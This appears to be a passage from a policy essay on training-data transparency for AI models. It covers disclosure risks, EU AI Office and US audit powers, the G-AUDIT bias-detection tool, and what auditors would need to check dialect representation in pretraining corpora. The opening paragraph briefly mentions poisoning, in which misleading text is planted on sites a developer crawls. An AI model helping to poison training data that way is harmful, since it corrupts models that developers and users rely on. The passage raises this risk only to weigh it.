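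The last objection is that disclosure could enable misuse. Someone who knows exactly which sites a developer crawls could plant misleading text there before the developer trains its next model. Anyone with enough computing power could also use a well-prepared corpus to train a model without safeguards. This second risk is smaller for ordinary web text, since anyone can already get the raw pages from Common Crawl, but a published corpus would save the work of selecting and cleaning them.

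All four objections are much weaker against publishing measurements of the data. A developer that reported the share of its tokens in AAL, before and after filtering, would not reproduce anyone's book or expose any patient, and would reveal little about how it trains its models. The share is hard to measure well, though. The usual dialect classifier is so unreliable that the developer would also have to report the classifier's error rate.

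### Showing the data to auditors in confidence

A developer could instead keep the corpus private but let selected auditors examine it. One question in the transparency index is whether any third party has direct access to a company's training data. No law yet gives independent auditors a general right to such access.

European regulators have more power than the public. Developers of general-purpose models, except some open models, must keep technical documentation for the AI Office that covers where the data came from, how they filtered it and how they looked for identifiable biases. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the start of enforcement, explains that the AI Office can now demand documents and information, evaluate models, and order changes. The Act's article on evaluations mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code, but not to the training corpus.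 The office could still request information about the corpus if that were necessary to check compliance.

The AI Office probably won't use these powers to look into dialect. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the office's first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Mondaq (2026) reports that requests sent to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the end of that month concerned security, such as how the companies test for cyber risks. Security is a reasonable priority for a small team, but this focus leaves the make-up of the training text unexamined.

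The Act has a stronger provision for high-risk systems, which can include medical devices. National authorities may obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. But the duty falls on the company that sells the system. A company that fine-tuned a closed model could hand over the patient records it used, but not the pretraining corpus, which it doesn't have. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

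In the United States, six large developers have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under an accord signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, Reuters reported on December 3. The terms of the audits are not yet public, so it is unclear whether the auditors will see training data. An audit of internal controls would not necessarily require access to it.

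A hospital or regulator that does have access needs a method for examining the data. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have developed one for medical datasets, called G-AUDIT. For every recorded attribute, such as a patient's sex or the type of camera, it estimates how much the attribute helps to predict the diagnosis and how easily a model could detect it in the image or text. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset of skin images in which many pictures from a cancer clinic included a ruler, so a model could learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

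The team tested G-AUDIT on skin images and on health-record text labelled for stigmatising language. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, a 2025 preprint on the method, also tests it on tables of intensive-care data. For several tasks using the health-record text, the note's medical specialty posed a greater risk of bias than the patient's sex or race, which an auditor who looked only at race and sex would have missed.

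G-AUDIT suits confidential audits well because a hospital could run it on its own computers and release only the scores. In its current form, it would not work on a pretraining corpus, because it needs a list of attributes and a label for each record, such as a diagnosis, and web pages come with neither. It also measures how attributes are related to labels but not whether there is enough text from a group, so a dataset with five AAL speakers could pass if their diagnoses resembled everyone else's.

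Auditors with confidential access to pretraining text would need at least three things that earlier audits of open corpora relied on. They would need to run their own searches and classifiers, since a developer's totals would not show the classifier's mistakes. They would need native speakers to read samples of the documents. They would also need a sample of the text that the filters removed, which developers may not have kept. To establish a cause, they would need the developer to retrain a model on altered text at the developer's expense.

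Outsiders could not repeat such an audit, so its errors would be harder to catch. Readers of *Data Caricatures* can see that two of its percentages do not match its counts only because the paper reports both. A confidentiality agreement that protected the documents could still let auditors publish their counts, the classifier they used and how often native speakers disagreed with it.
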